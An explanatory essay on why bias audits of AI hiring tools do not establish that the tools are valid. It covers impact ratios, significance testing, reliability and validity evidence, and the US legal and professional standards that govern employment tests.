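# Fairness audits of AI tools whose validity has not been shown

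## What do a bias audit and a validation study each measure?

Many employers use software to screen job applicants before a person looks at the applications. The software scores a résumé, a questionnaire, a recorded interview or a set of short games, and the employer uses the score to decide who advances. Two common ways to check such a tool are a bias audit and a validation study. A bias audit compares the tool's outcomes across demographic groups, usually by looking at the share of each group that passes. A validation study gathers evidence on whether the scores are suitable for the employer's use of them, for instance whether people who score well later do the job well. New York City law requires a bias audit. An employer can commission either check without the other, and people can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on both.

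The tools vary a good deal. Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2024), in *Bias audit laws*, describe automated video interviews, in which a machine learning model scores a recording and infers the candidate's personality or fit from verbal and non-verbal cues. They also describe image-based tests and games that infer attributes such as cognitive ability from how a person plays. Other tools screen résumés; Amazon abandoned one before using it because it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, reviewed the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019. Questionnaires were the most common product, offered by 11 vendors, while six vendors analysed video and six offered games. Many sold more than one type.

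Suppose an employer uses a tool to score 500 applicants, 300 men and 200 women, and interviews everyone above the pass mark. An auditor checking whether men and women pass at similar rates needs to know each applicant's sex and whether the applicant passed. A researcher checking whether the scores relate to the job needs further data, such as sales figures a year after hiring or results on an established test of the same attribute. The employer usually has neither when the tool scores the applicants. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) puts the question about the job in a form that fits any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination.

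### Comparing pass rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes. The group's impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| Group | Applicants | Number who pass | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 150 | 150/300 = 0.50 | 0.50/0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 70 | 70/200 = 0.35 | 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 |

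The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantial difference in selection rates between groups. The women's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold. With men passing at 50%, the tool would have to pass at least 80 women to reach it. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), which the EEOC now plans to rescind, according to the National Law Review.

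A ratio alone takes no account of how many people are in the pool. The guidelines allow for this in both directions. A ratio under 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact where the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio over 0.8 may amount to it where the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A standard significance test for two selection rates compares the gap between them with the size of gap that chance tends to produce:

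z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the rate for the whole pool, 220/500 or 0.44. In the example, z is 0.15/0.045, or about 3.3. By convention, statisticians call a difference significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap at least this wide would occur in roughly one pool in a thousand.

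If the pool is only 30 men and 20 women, and 15 men and 7 women pass, the impact ratio is still 0.70, but z falls to about 1.05. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in nearly a third of such pools. If one more woman passed, the ratio would be exactly 0.80, which is no longer below the four-fifths threshold. (For groups this small, a statistician would probably prefer an exact test, such as Fisher's, to the formula above.) In a very large pool, z can be high even when the ratio is above four-fifths. If 15,000 of 30,000 men and 9,000 of 20,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.90 and z is about 11. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that gap, but someone still has to judge whether five percentage points matter.

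The audit's result also depends on the pass mark, sometimes heavily, even when the scores stay the same. Suppose the scores of men and women both follow a bell curve of the same width, and half the men and 35% of the women pass, as in the table. If the pass mark drops by one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread), about 84% of men and 73% of women pass, a ratio of 0.87. If it rises by one standard deviation instead, the rates are about 16% and 8%, a ratio close to 0.52. Hilliard and colleagues report a real case from a 2023 analysis of recruitment data by Filippi and colleagues. The four-fifths rule flagged no group when the pass mark was the average score, Black candidates when it was the median, and both Black candidates and candidates of two or more ethnicities when it was the company's own pass mark. An auditor who has the scores but not the employer's pass mark can therefore find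 a difference that never arises in practice or miss one that does.

This arithmetic does not explain why the groups' results differ. The women in the pool might have less of some skill that the job needs, or the scores might depend on something the job does not need, such as advanced reading ability for work that requires only basic literacy. Both would produce the same table, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the scores measure.

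### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent scores are when the same person or input is measured again. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If 100 applicants each record two interviews three weeks apart, the correlation between their first and second scores is the tool's test–retest reliability.

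Checking that a scoring model gives the same video file the same score each time is a weaker test of reliability than comparing its scores for two interviews with the same person. The model may well pass the first check, but the employer wants to know about the person, who will not give the same interview twice. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) point out that interviewees improve with practice, vary in mood and anxiety, and may talk about different events the second time. They also argue that test–retest figures suit these tools better than Cronbach's alpha, the index psychologists most often use for questionnaires. Alpha reflects how well the items in a test agree with one another, but a machine learning model uses whatever mixture of cues best predicts its target, and there is no particular reason for pitch, word choice and smiling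 to agree.

In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any other variable can be no higher than the square root of the score's reliability. This maximum is about 0.71 at a reliability of 0.5 and zero at a reliability of zero, where the score is pure noise. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity, but it is not sufficient, because a tool can measure the wrong thing very consistently. For example, an interview scorer that responds mainly to microphone quality would give the same applicant on the same laptop nearly the same score every time, but the score would mainly reflect the laptop's microphone.

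### The kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. Under the EEOC's guidelines, three types of study count as evidence of validity. They differ in what the researcher compares the score with.

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the construct, the attribute the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a vendor offers a puzzle game as a measure of problem solving, and an employer uses it to choose network technicians. Under the guidelines, the evidence must show that the game measures candidates' problem-solving ability and that this ability is important for success as a technician. The second requirement is easy to overlook when the vendor specializes in measuring problem solving.

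A test has content validity if it is a fair sample of the work. The standard example, which Raghavan and colleagues also use, is a programming exercise for a programming job. People who know the job compare the tasks in the test with the tasks in the job, so no correlation is necessary. This kind of evidence is much easier to produce for a work sample than for a tool that scores tone of voice.

Criterion-related validity is the correlation between scores and an outcome that matters, such as job performance. An employer might score 400 applicants for sales posts, hire some of them, and correlate the hires' scores with their sales after a year. Or it could test its current salespeople, whose sales figures it already has. This is quicker, but the results come from people who are not competing for a job. Either study is only as good as its outcome measure. If supervisors rate people highly for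 being talkative, a tool that detects talkativeness will appear to predict performance.

Most of the evidence for construct validity comes in two parts. Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that it does not agree too closely with measures of different constructs. Suppose a video tool scores conscientiousness. If the score correlates at 0.5 with trained interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness, that is convergent evidence. If it also correlates at 0.6 with their ratings of extraversion, that is evidence against discriminant validity, and the tool is more likely measuring how outgoing people seem on camera.

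The ratings used to validate a tool are also imperfect measures of the trait. Hickman and colleagues trained some models to predict how interviewees rated their own personality traits and others to predict how interviewers rated those traits from the videos. People flatter themselves, and interviewers see only what the recording shows. Agreement with either kind of rating is therefore indirect evidence about the trait, and a reader should know which kind a vendor has used.

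### How to read a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3

Correlations between a hiring test and job performance are often about this size, which looks small. They are commonly squared to give the share of variation in performance they correspond to, which is 4% for a correlation of 0.2 and 9% for 0.3. These percentages make such tests sound less useful than they are. It helps to think about who gets hired. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the share of applicants in the top half on the test who would also be in the top half on performance is as follows.

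| Correlation | Share of top-half scorers who would be top-half performers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |

So at a correlation of 0.3, the employer is wrong about four of every ten people in the top half of scorers, which makes the score a poor basis for telling any one applicant that they cannot do the job. But selecting by score still helps over many hires. An employer that takes the top fifth of scorers would get people who perform, on average, about 0.4 standard deviations better than the whole pool at a correlation of 0.3, and about 0.3 better at 0.2.

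A correlation from a small validation study is imprecise. With 50 employees, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.45, which includes zero, so the tool may predict nothing. With 1,000 employees, the interval is 0.14 to 0.26. The reported correlation also depends on whether it has been corrected. Employers have performance data only for the people they hired, and if those were mostly high scorers, the narrow range of scores tends to lower the correlation. Unreliable supervisor ratings also lower it. Psychologists often adjust for both. Correcting for ratings with a reliability of 0.5, for example, raises an observed correlation of 0.20 to 0.28. The adjustment is legitimate when its assumptions hold, but a corrected correlation from one study is not comparable with a raw one from another.

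### Valid for what?

Evidence supports a particular reading of a score for a particular decision, so the phrase "a validated tool", which vendors and employers use, is incomplete. A conscientiousness score might be good enough to start a conversation with a career coach but not nearly good enough to reject an applicant. Under the EEOC's guidelines, even within a single hiring process, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not justify using it to rank the people who pass.

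This matters more for automated tools because an employer can easily move them to a new setting. Hickman and colleagues note that some vendors let employers use a scoring model with interview questions that differ from those in its training data. A question about a conflict with a colleague and a question about a technical project draw out different behaviour, so evidence from the first may not carry over to the second, even though the product name, and perhaps the software, is the same.

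Researchers may have shown that a tool is valid for a given use, shown that it is invalid, or not tested it at all. A tool has been shown to be valid if adequate evidence supports using its scores that way, and invalid if a competent study found that the scores fail to predict the outcome or track something else. Critics often call untested tools worthless, and vendors often treat the absence of bad results as a good result. An untested tool might work very well, but an employer that relies on it has no grounds for saying so.

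A validation study that finds almost no correlation can still leave a tool's validity unknown. If a researcher finds a correlation of 0.05 among 50 employees, the 95% interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.32, so it is still quite possible that the tool is useful. With 1,000 employees, the same correlation has an upper limit of about 0.11. That is decent evidence that the tool does not usefully predict this outcome in this job, unless the range of scores was very narrow or the outcome measure very poor.

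An outsider also can't tell an untested tool from one that its vendor has tested in private. Of the 18 vendors whose websites Raghavan and colleagues searched in 2019, 15 mentioned bias, adverse impact or legal compliance. Only five mentioned validation, and two of those said only that they had done it. Raghavan and colleagues note that vendors may do more than they disclose. For the 13 vendors that didn't mention validation, the public record therefore did not show whether the tools were valid.

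## Can a tool that predicts nothing pass a disparate impact test?

A tool that scores applicants at random will usually pass, and almost always will if the applicant pool is large. Disparate impact is the legal theory under which a neutral practice with adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The usual first test compares selection rates across groups. The argument that a random tool passes this test has three premises.

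1. The test uses only the groups' selection rates.
2. If scores are unrelated to group, every group has the same expected selection rate, wherever the employer sets the pass mark.
3. Random scores are unrelated to group.

If a tool selects applicants at random, the expected selection rates are equal across groups, and the impact ratio differs from 1 only through sampling error. This is true whatever the job requires. A tool that ranks applicants by the last digit of their phone number would pass for the same reason, even though it always gives the same applicant the same score.

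A court can also consider whether a tool is valid, but validity comes up as the employer's defence, after someone has established a disparity. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the EEOC's guidelines require an employer to validate a selection procedure only if it has adverse impact. A tool that selects at random would not normally produce a disparity, so the employer would not have to show that it is valid.

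Sampling error can be large in small pools. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 44% chance of passing, the overall pass rate in the earlier example. With 300 men and 200 women, the impact ratio would fall below 0.8 about 3% of the time. With 30 men and 20 women, it would fall below 0.8 nearly half the time. A small employer might therefore see a random tool fail, while an auditor who pooled data from many employers would see it pass.

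### Mixing noise into a score

Most real tools are probably neither perfect nor random. Suppose a score's validity, its correlation with job performance within each group, is 0.30. Group A scores half a standard deviation higher than group B on average, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. If the pass mark is group A's median, 50% of group A and about 31% of group B pass. The impact ratio is 0.62, well short of four-fifths.

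Now the vendor mixes in random noise:

diluted score = 0.5 × original score + 0.87 × noise

The noise has the same spread as the original score and no relation to group or performance. The squares of the two weights add up to about 1, so the diluted score also has the same spread. The group gap halves to 0.25 standard deviations because the noise has the same average in both groups, and validity halves to 0.15.

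The table compares the original score, the diluted score and pure noise at two pass marks. The gain is how much better, on average, the people in group A who pass would perform than group A as a whole, measured in standard deviations of performance.

| Score | Validity | Impact ratio when half of group A pass | Gain | Impact ratio when the top 20% of group A pass | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
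| Original | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Diluted | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Pure noise | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

With the pass mark at the median, the diluted score just reaches the four-fifths threshold, but diluting it has halved the employer's benefit from testing. Someone who saw only the impact ratios would think the tool improved steadily from the top row to the bottom. At the stricter pass mark, the diluted score fails with a ratio of 0.69. To reach 0.80 there, the vendor would have to cut the weight on the original score to about 0.31, which would leave a validity of roughly 0.09.

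It seems unlikely that any vendor adds noise on purpose, but an unreliable test already contains noise, which has the same effect on the audit. If a vendor shortens a test to keep applicants from dropping out, the scores will usually become less reliable. That lowers the test's validity and also narrows the gap between groups, so the shorter test would look better in a bias audit.

Vendors also change their models to reduce adverse impact. Raghavan and colleagues found several that removed or down-weighted features correlated with group membership until the disparity was small enough. HireVue and pymetrics said this could be done with little loss of accuracy. That is quite possible if the removed features reflected group membership and had little to do with the job. If they also carried information about performance, removing them has much the same effect as adding noise. The impact ratio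 rises in both cases, so the employer would need a validation study of the revised model to know which had happened.

An employer can equalize selection rates without losing any of this information by scoring people against their own group. If the employer takes the top half of group A and the top half of group B, the impact ratio is 1.00 and the validity within each group is still 0.30. The US Employment Service did something like this with the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test from the 1940s, reporting scores as percentiles within three ethnic categories. A National Academy of Sciences study recommended continuing the practice, on the grounds that minority applicants would otherwise suffer more false rejections. The Department of Justice challenged it in 1986 as disparate treatment, meaning the explicit use of a protected characteristic, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act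 of 1991. The comparison still shows that a perfect impact ratio is compatible with a validity of 0.30 as well as zero.

### Valid tests can fail and useless ones can too

Conversely, a test that predicts performance can fail the four-fifths rule if the groups' average scores differ enough. The standard example is the cognitive ability test, which measures general reasoning with verbal, numerical and similar problems.

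Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, list validity estimates for about two dozen selection methods and, for most of them, the average score gap between Black and White test takers. The validity estimates come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and measure how well each method predicts overall job performance. Four of the methods appear below. The impact ratios are calculated from the gaps, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

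| Method | Validity | Black–White gap (standard deviations) | Impact ratio when half of White applicants pass | Impact ratio when the top 20% of White applicants pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Openness to experience (a personality trait) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

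In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score the answers in a set way. It is the best predictor in the table, but it passes only at the lenient pass mark and fails at the strict one. The openness questionnaire predicts almost nothing and passes at both. The cognitive test predicts performance moderately well and fails badly.

The random-tool argument does not apply to every invalid tool. Years of experience is nearly useless for predicting overall performance, but it fails the test because it has a large group gap. An invalid tool passes only if whatever drives its scores is unrelated to group. The interview scorer from the section on reliability, which responds mainly to microphone quality, would fail if one group tended to own cheaper laptops. In a large enough sample, a pass therefore makes it unlikely that the tool separates the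 audited groups strongly at that pass mark, but it is not evidence that the scores have anything to do with the work.

Some caution is needed with these numbers because several of the gaps come from samples that were not purely job applicants, and because validity varies between settings. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80% of validities between 0.18 and 0.66. The figures for experience and openness are also averages, so either might predict performance in a particular job. Still, meta-analyses have found that both predict performance poorly on average, whereas a new tool that nobody has studied has no validity estimate.

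### How good are cognitive tests?

For decades, most personnel psychologists would have put cognitive tests at the top of that table. A 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter gave them a validity of 0.51. The lower figure comes from *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), and psychologists still debate it.

The argument is about how far to correct for range restriction, the lowering of a correlation when the people hired have a narrower range of scores than the applicants. The simplest correction, which strictly applies only where the employer hired on the test alone, is

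corrected r = U × r / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

where r is the observed correlation and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. Suppose r is 0.25. If the employees' scores are 90% as spread out as the applicants', the corrected value is about 0.28. If they are only 70% as spread out, it is about 0.35. A good deal therefore depends on how much restriction the researcher assumes.

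To calculate U, a researcher needs applicants' scores, which generally come from predictive studies. These test applicants and measure their performance later. But about 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses were concurrent, which means they tested people who already worked for the employer. Most of these employees had been hired without the test, so Sackett and colleagues argue that the range of their scores was probably not much narrower than that of applicants. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction from predictive studies to all the studies. Without it, the estimated validity of cognitive tests falls from 0.51 to 0.31.

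Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that a lack of good data on range restriction does not show that there was none. They cite older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar observed correlations, which would be surprising if restriction had badly affected only the predictive studies. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national norms, adjusted downwards, rather than make no correction. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, add that the new ranking compares some corrected validities with uncorrected ones, so part of the difference between methods may be an artefact.

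These are serious objections to the exact ranking. The similar correlations are only indirect evidence, though, because the two kinds of study differ in other ways, such as how hard people try on a test that won't affect whether they get the job. Newer data also point to a lower figure. Sackett and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Griebie and colleagues of 113 studies from this century, which found an average validity of 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after. The studies behind the 1998 estimate were all at least 50 years old and mostly from manufacturing. Griebie and colleagues suggest that jobs now depend more on teamwork, which cognitive tests predict less well.

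Cognitive tests have some predictive validity on all of these estimates. But the impact ratio in the table is 0.43 whether that validity is 0.51, 0.31 or 0.23, because the ratio depends only on the pass mark and the gap between the groups' scores. The recent revision of the validity estimate would therefore not have changed the result of any bias audit.

### Does diversity cost validity?

The old estimates implied what psychologists call the validity–diversity trade-off. If the best predictor of performance also had the largest group gap, an employer that wanted a more diverse intake would have to accept worse predictions. The noise example shows the same trade-off, since each increase in the impact ratio lowers validity.

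But an employer can choose different methods instead of diluting one score. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of a combination of six: a cognitive test, a structured interview, a questionnaire about the applicant's past, and tests of conscientiousness, integrity and situational judgement. Dropping the cognitive test cuts the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, likewise conclude that leaving out cognitive tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. They find that employers must still give up some validity to reach an impact ratio of 0.80, though less than psychologists used to think.

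How small the trade-off is depends partly on the range restriction dispute. If Oh and colleagues are right that the corrections for cognitive tests should be larger, dropping those tests loses more predictive validity. Practitioners already disagree about whether to use them. The University of Surrey (2024) describes a proposal by Woods and Patterson to remove cognitive test scores from selection for graduate and professional jobs, while Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue for keeping them.

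Structured interviews take up interviewers' time, which makes them hard to use on thousands of applicants, and good biographical questionnaires need large samples to develop. This is part of the appeal of automated tools. An automated interview that was as valid as a structured one and as inexpensive as a questionnaire would be very useful. Sackett and colleagues say that readers often asked how the new formats compare with the old ones, but that in 2023 there was not yet enough evidence to answer.

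### Is a lottery at least fair?

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer the random tool. A lottery gives every applicant the same chance whatever their race or sex, and many hiring managers do not. If the alternative is a manager who favours graduates of their own university, a lottery might well be better for applicants, even if the employer gains nothing from it.

Philosophers who have written about arbitrary algorithms concede that an employer that screens people badly is mainly failing to serve its own interests, and that it has no general duty to applicants to serve those interests well. They hold that a single arbitrary rejection may frustrate an applicant but does not wrong them. But an employer that announces its criteria and then ignores them may wrong the applicants who relied on the announcement. This seems to apply when an employer presents a tool as a measure of problem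 solving and the tool does not measure it.

They object to arbitrary exclusion at scale. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which passes half its applicants. If every employer runs its own lottery, the chance of ten rejections is about one in a thousand. If all ten instead use the same tool, which gives each person a fixed, arbitrary score, they will all reject the same half of applicants. The expected impact ratio is 1.00 in both cases.

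The difference between unreliable and invalid tools matters morally here. A score that is pure noise changes each time a person takes the test, so bad luck with one employer does not carry over to the next. A reliable but invalid score stays much the same, so a person who scores badly is marked down by every employer that uses the tool. A machine learning model can produce such a score by picking up a coincidence in its training data. If the few graduates of a small college in the data happened to be poor employees, the model may mark down everyone who went there, and those people need not belong to any group that an audit compares.

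A valid tool that many employers share also rejects the same people repeatedly, and that may be objectionable. But those employers at least have a reason to use it, since the scores help them find people who do the job well. Employers using an arbitrary tool have no such benefit to weigh against the harm. The philosophers propose that employers could draw at random from several models of about equal accuracy, so that no single model's quirks affect a person's chances at every employer. That makes sense for models that work reasonably well. If none of them predicts anything, drawing at random only turns a fixed arbitrary rule back into a lottery.

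The defence of the lottery is fairly strong for an employer that draws names openly and makes a new draw each time. It is much weaker for a commercial product that gives the same person the same unfounded score at many companies. Applicants may have spent half an hour on the test, and they have no way to tell that the score is unfounded.

### The assumption that the tools work

People who care about unfair algorithms may rely on this test despite its gap because they assume the tools work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that policymakers, researchers and even critics of AI tend to take for granted that deployed systems do what their makers claim, which they call the functionality assumption. One of their examples is audits of hiring tools, which they say concentrate on the four-fifths rule and "rarely mention product validation processes".

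They find the same assumption in technical research on fairness. Researchers often treat fairness as something to balance against accuracy, which assumes that the unconstrained model has enough accuracy to lose. One well-known method removes disparate impact while keeping each group's members in their original order. As Raji and colleagues note, this makes sense only if the original order was right. Applied to a random score, the method would preserve a meaningless ranking. Similarly, the trade-off in the noise example exists only because the original score had a validity of 0.30.

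To show that failure is common enough to matter, Raji and colleagues searched a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and picked out 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted the causes into four types: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do. Inferring criminality from a face, for example, is an impossible task because there is no plausible link between the data and what the system is supposed to predict.

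These cases show that many deployed systems have failed, in varied ways. We cannot use them to estimate what share of AI products fail, because the researchers chose them for their failures, and they are little evidence about any particular hiring tool. AI has improved enormously since 2021, but better speech recognition or language understanding does not show that a given interview score predicts performance in a given job. The point about hiring audits therefore does not depend on AI being generally bad.

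Not everyone makes the assumption. Raji and colleagues themselves point to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose guidelines for AI in medical devices strongly emphasize performance, and to requirements in the EU's draft AI Act. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists products that fail to work as advertised among the risks of general-purpose AI. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that attempts impossible tasks, proposes making functionality and validity central to AI policy in general. It argues that such rules would catch systems that cannot work, so the law would not have to name each one.

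## When do law and professional standards require proof of validity?

Under US discrimination law, an employer generally has to prove that a test is valid only after someone has shown that it has adverse impact. Professional standards call for evidence of validity regardless of group results, but they are not law. Starting in December 2027, the European Union will require hiring software to be accurate, also regardless of group results.

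### The three steps of a disparate impact case

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court first interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, to prohibit disparate impact. Workers at a Duke Power plant in North Carolina needed a high school diploma, passing scores on two standard tests, or both, to get the better jobs. The company had never seriously studied whether either requirement related to the work. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that opposes such liability, recounts that both requirements had a disparate impact on Black workers and that the company introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It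 held that a requirement that excludes Black workers and has no demonstrated relation to the job is unlawful even if the employer had good intentions.

Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court considered an employer that did have a validity study. Shortly before the trial, Albemarle had hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at its paper mill and left the managers to compare employees' test scores with supervisors' rankings of them. The scores correlated with the rankings in some groups of jobs and not in others. The Court found the study inadequate, which meant that an employer could not satisfy a court just by producing one. Nobody knew what criteria the supervisors had used in their rankings. The study also covered experienced white workers near the top of the job ladder, while the mill used the tests on young, inexperienced applicants, many of whom were not white.

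In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made the employer's task easier by requiring it to produce only some evidence of a business justification. The worker then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A disparate-impact case now has three steps.

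1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a different practice that would meet the employer's needs with less harm, as the National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) puts it in plain language. Under the statute, the employer must also have refused to adopt that practice.

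At the second step, the employer carries the burden of proof, so it loses if nobody has studied the tool's validity, just as it would if studies had shown the tool to be invalid. Burrows gives the example of a trucking company that settled with the EEOC in 2021. The company had turned women away because of a test, and it had no evidence that the test related to driving a truck. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. Burrows adds that the test did not measure job-relevant skills, which may well be right, but the EEOC did not have to prove it.

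If no worker can show a disparity, the case ends at the first step, whether the tool is valid, invalid or untested. The 1991 Act explicitly says that an employer does not have to show business necessity if it shows that its practice does not cause the disparate impact.

### What the Uniform Guidelines accept as evidence

Title VII does not define "job related", so employers and courts have relied heavily on the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC, the Justice Department and two other federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978. Under section 3(A), using a procedure that has adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it as the guidelines prescribe.

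The guidelines limit which of the three kinds of validity evidence an employer can use. They rule out content validity for tests that claim to measure traits such as intelligence, personality, judgement or leadership, which includes most tools that infer traits from video or games. To show construct validity, the employer normally also needs a criterion-related study that links the construct to work behaviour in the job. An employer using a tool that scores conscientiousness from a recorded interview will therefore probably have to correlate the scores with some measure of work.

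The guidelines generally expect that correlation to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 50 employees, the observed correlation has to be at least about 0.28. A tool with a true validity of 0.20 would reach significance in fewer than a third of studies of that size, but in about 98% of studies with 400 employees. A small employer can therefore fail to validate a useful tool. That failure counts against the employer in court, although it is not evidence that the tool is invalid.

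An employer may rely on a vendor's study under certain conditions, for instance if the job studied is similar enough to its own. The 1978 guidelines do not accept the vendor's reputation, promotional literature, testimonials, figures on how widely a test is used, or inferences from the test's name as evidence of validity. This rule is sensible for current AI products too.

The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study, and argues that typical employers find them incomprehensible. The office wants the EEOC to drop the rules, so it has an interest in making them look absurd. Still, the paperwork is a real burden, and it gives employers a good reason to avoid reaching the second step.

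### How the gap gets into the law

Section 1(B) of the guidelines does not require employers to conduct a validity study "where no adverse impact results". The next sentence encourages every employer to use valid procedures but sets no penalty for those who don't. Section 6 also allows an employer whose test has adverse impact to replace it with another procedure instead of validating it. The replacement should be "as job related as possible", which is a much looser requirement than a validation study.

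Suppose an employer's reasoning test passes 50% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.50. The employer can spend a year validating the test, with a fair chance of losing at the second or third step of a disparate-impact case, or it can buy a game that passes both groups at 50% but has no evidence of validity. Under Title VII, the game is the safer choice, even if only the reasoning test predicts job performance.

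The exemption makes more sense given the purpose of Title VII, which Congress passed to stop discrimination. A test that is useless for everyone need not discriminate against anyone, and employers have their own reasons to want tests that work. On this view, requiring employers to validate every test would turn a civil rights law into a law on the quality of management. That is a fair defence of the statute, but the exemption also makes compliance with Title VII poor evidence that a tool works.

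The Office of Legal Counsel objects instead that the exemption hardly exists. It argues that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group, and that an employer often cannot know whether a practice has such an impact until it has done the statistics. This argument is reasonable for cognitive tests and degree requirements, but much less convincing for a tool whose scores are unrelated to group membership, or for one that the vendor has adjusted until the groups' selection rates are close.

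The exemption also may not protect an employer whose tool has an adverse impact at one stage of hiring, even if the process as a whole has none. Under section 4(C), the agencies will usually not examine the separate stages in that situation. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let workers challenge a single test even though the employer's final promotions favoured their group.

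### Disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 comes closer to addressing what a test measures. An employer must choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skill or aptitude the test "purports to measure", rather than an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. A separate provision requires the employer to show that a test is job-related if it screens out, or tends to screen out, people with disabilities.

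Suppose a vendor sells a game as a measure of planning, but the score depends partly on how fast the player clicks. An applicant with a hand tremor plans well but scores badly. Under the Act, the problem is that the game has measured the tremor. In test validation terms, manual speed has contaminated a score meant to represent planning. The applicant can make this argument without an impact ratio, and one person's result can be enough. This is useful because disabilities vary so much that a comparison of selection rates would often group together people whom the test affects quite differently.

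But the accuracy provision covers only impairments of sensory, manual or speaking skills, and only whether the impairment has distorted the score. If the game measures nothing at all, the applicant with the tremor does no worse than anyone else, and the tremor has not distorted the score. If the game measures planning accurately but the job requires no planning, the applicant would have to use the screening-out provision, which again applies only if the test excluded people because of disability.

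### Professional standards

Psychologists who develop tests follow two main documents. Three US associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose 2014 edition treats validity as the most fundamental consideration in developing and evaluating a test. Its first standard is that developers should state each intended interpretation of a score for a specified use and provide validity evidence for each. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, which apply the same approach to hiring. Both documents call for this evidence whether or not there is a difference between groups.

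Both documents also reject equal outcomes as the definition of a fair test. As Raghavan and colleagues explain, the SIOP Principles tell practitioners to look instead for predictive bias, which occurs when a test systematically over- or underestimates how well members of some group will perform. If women who score 60 do the job better than men who score 60, the test underestimates women. A psychologist could therefore accept a test that fails the four-fifths rule, provided that a given score predicts the same job performance in each group.

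A useless tool can also pass a check for predictive bias. If men and women perform equally well on average, the best prediction from a random score is that average for everyone. This prediction is neither too high nor too low for either group, so the tool has no predictive bias. The random tool falls short of the professional documents only because they also call for validity evidence.

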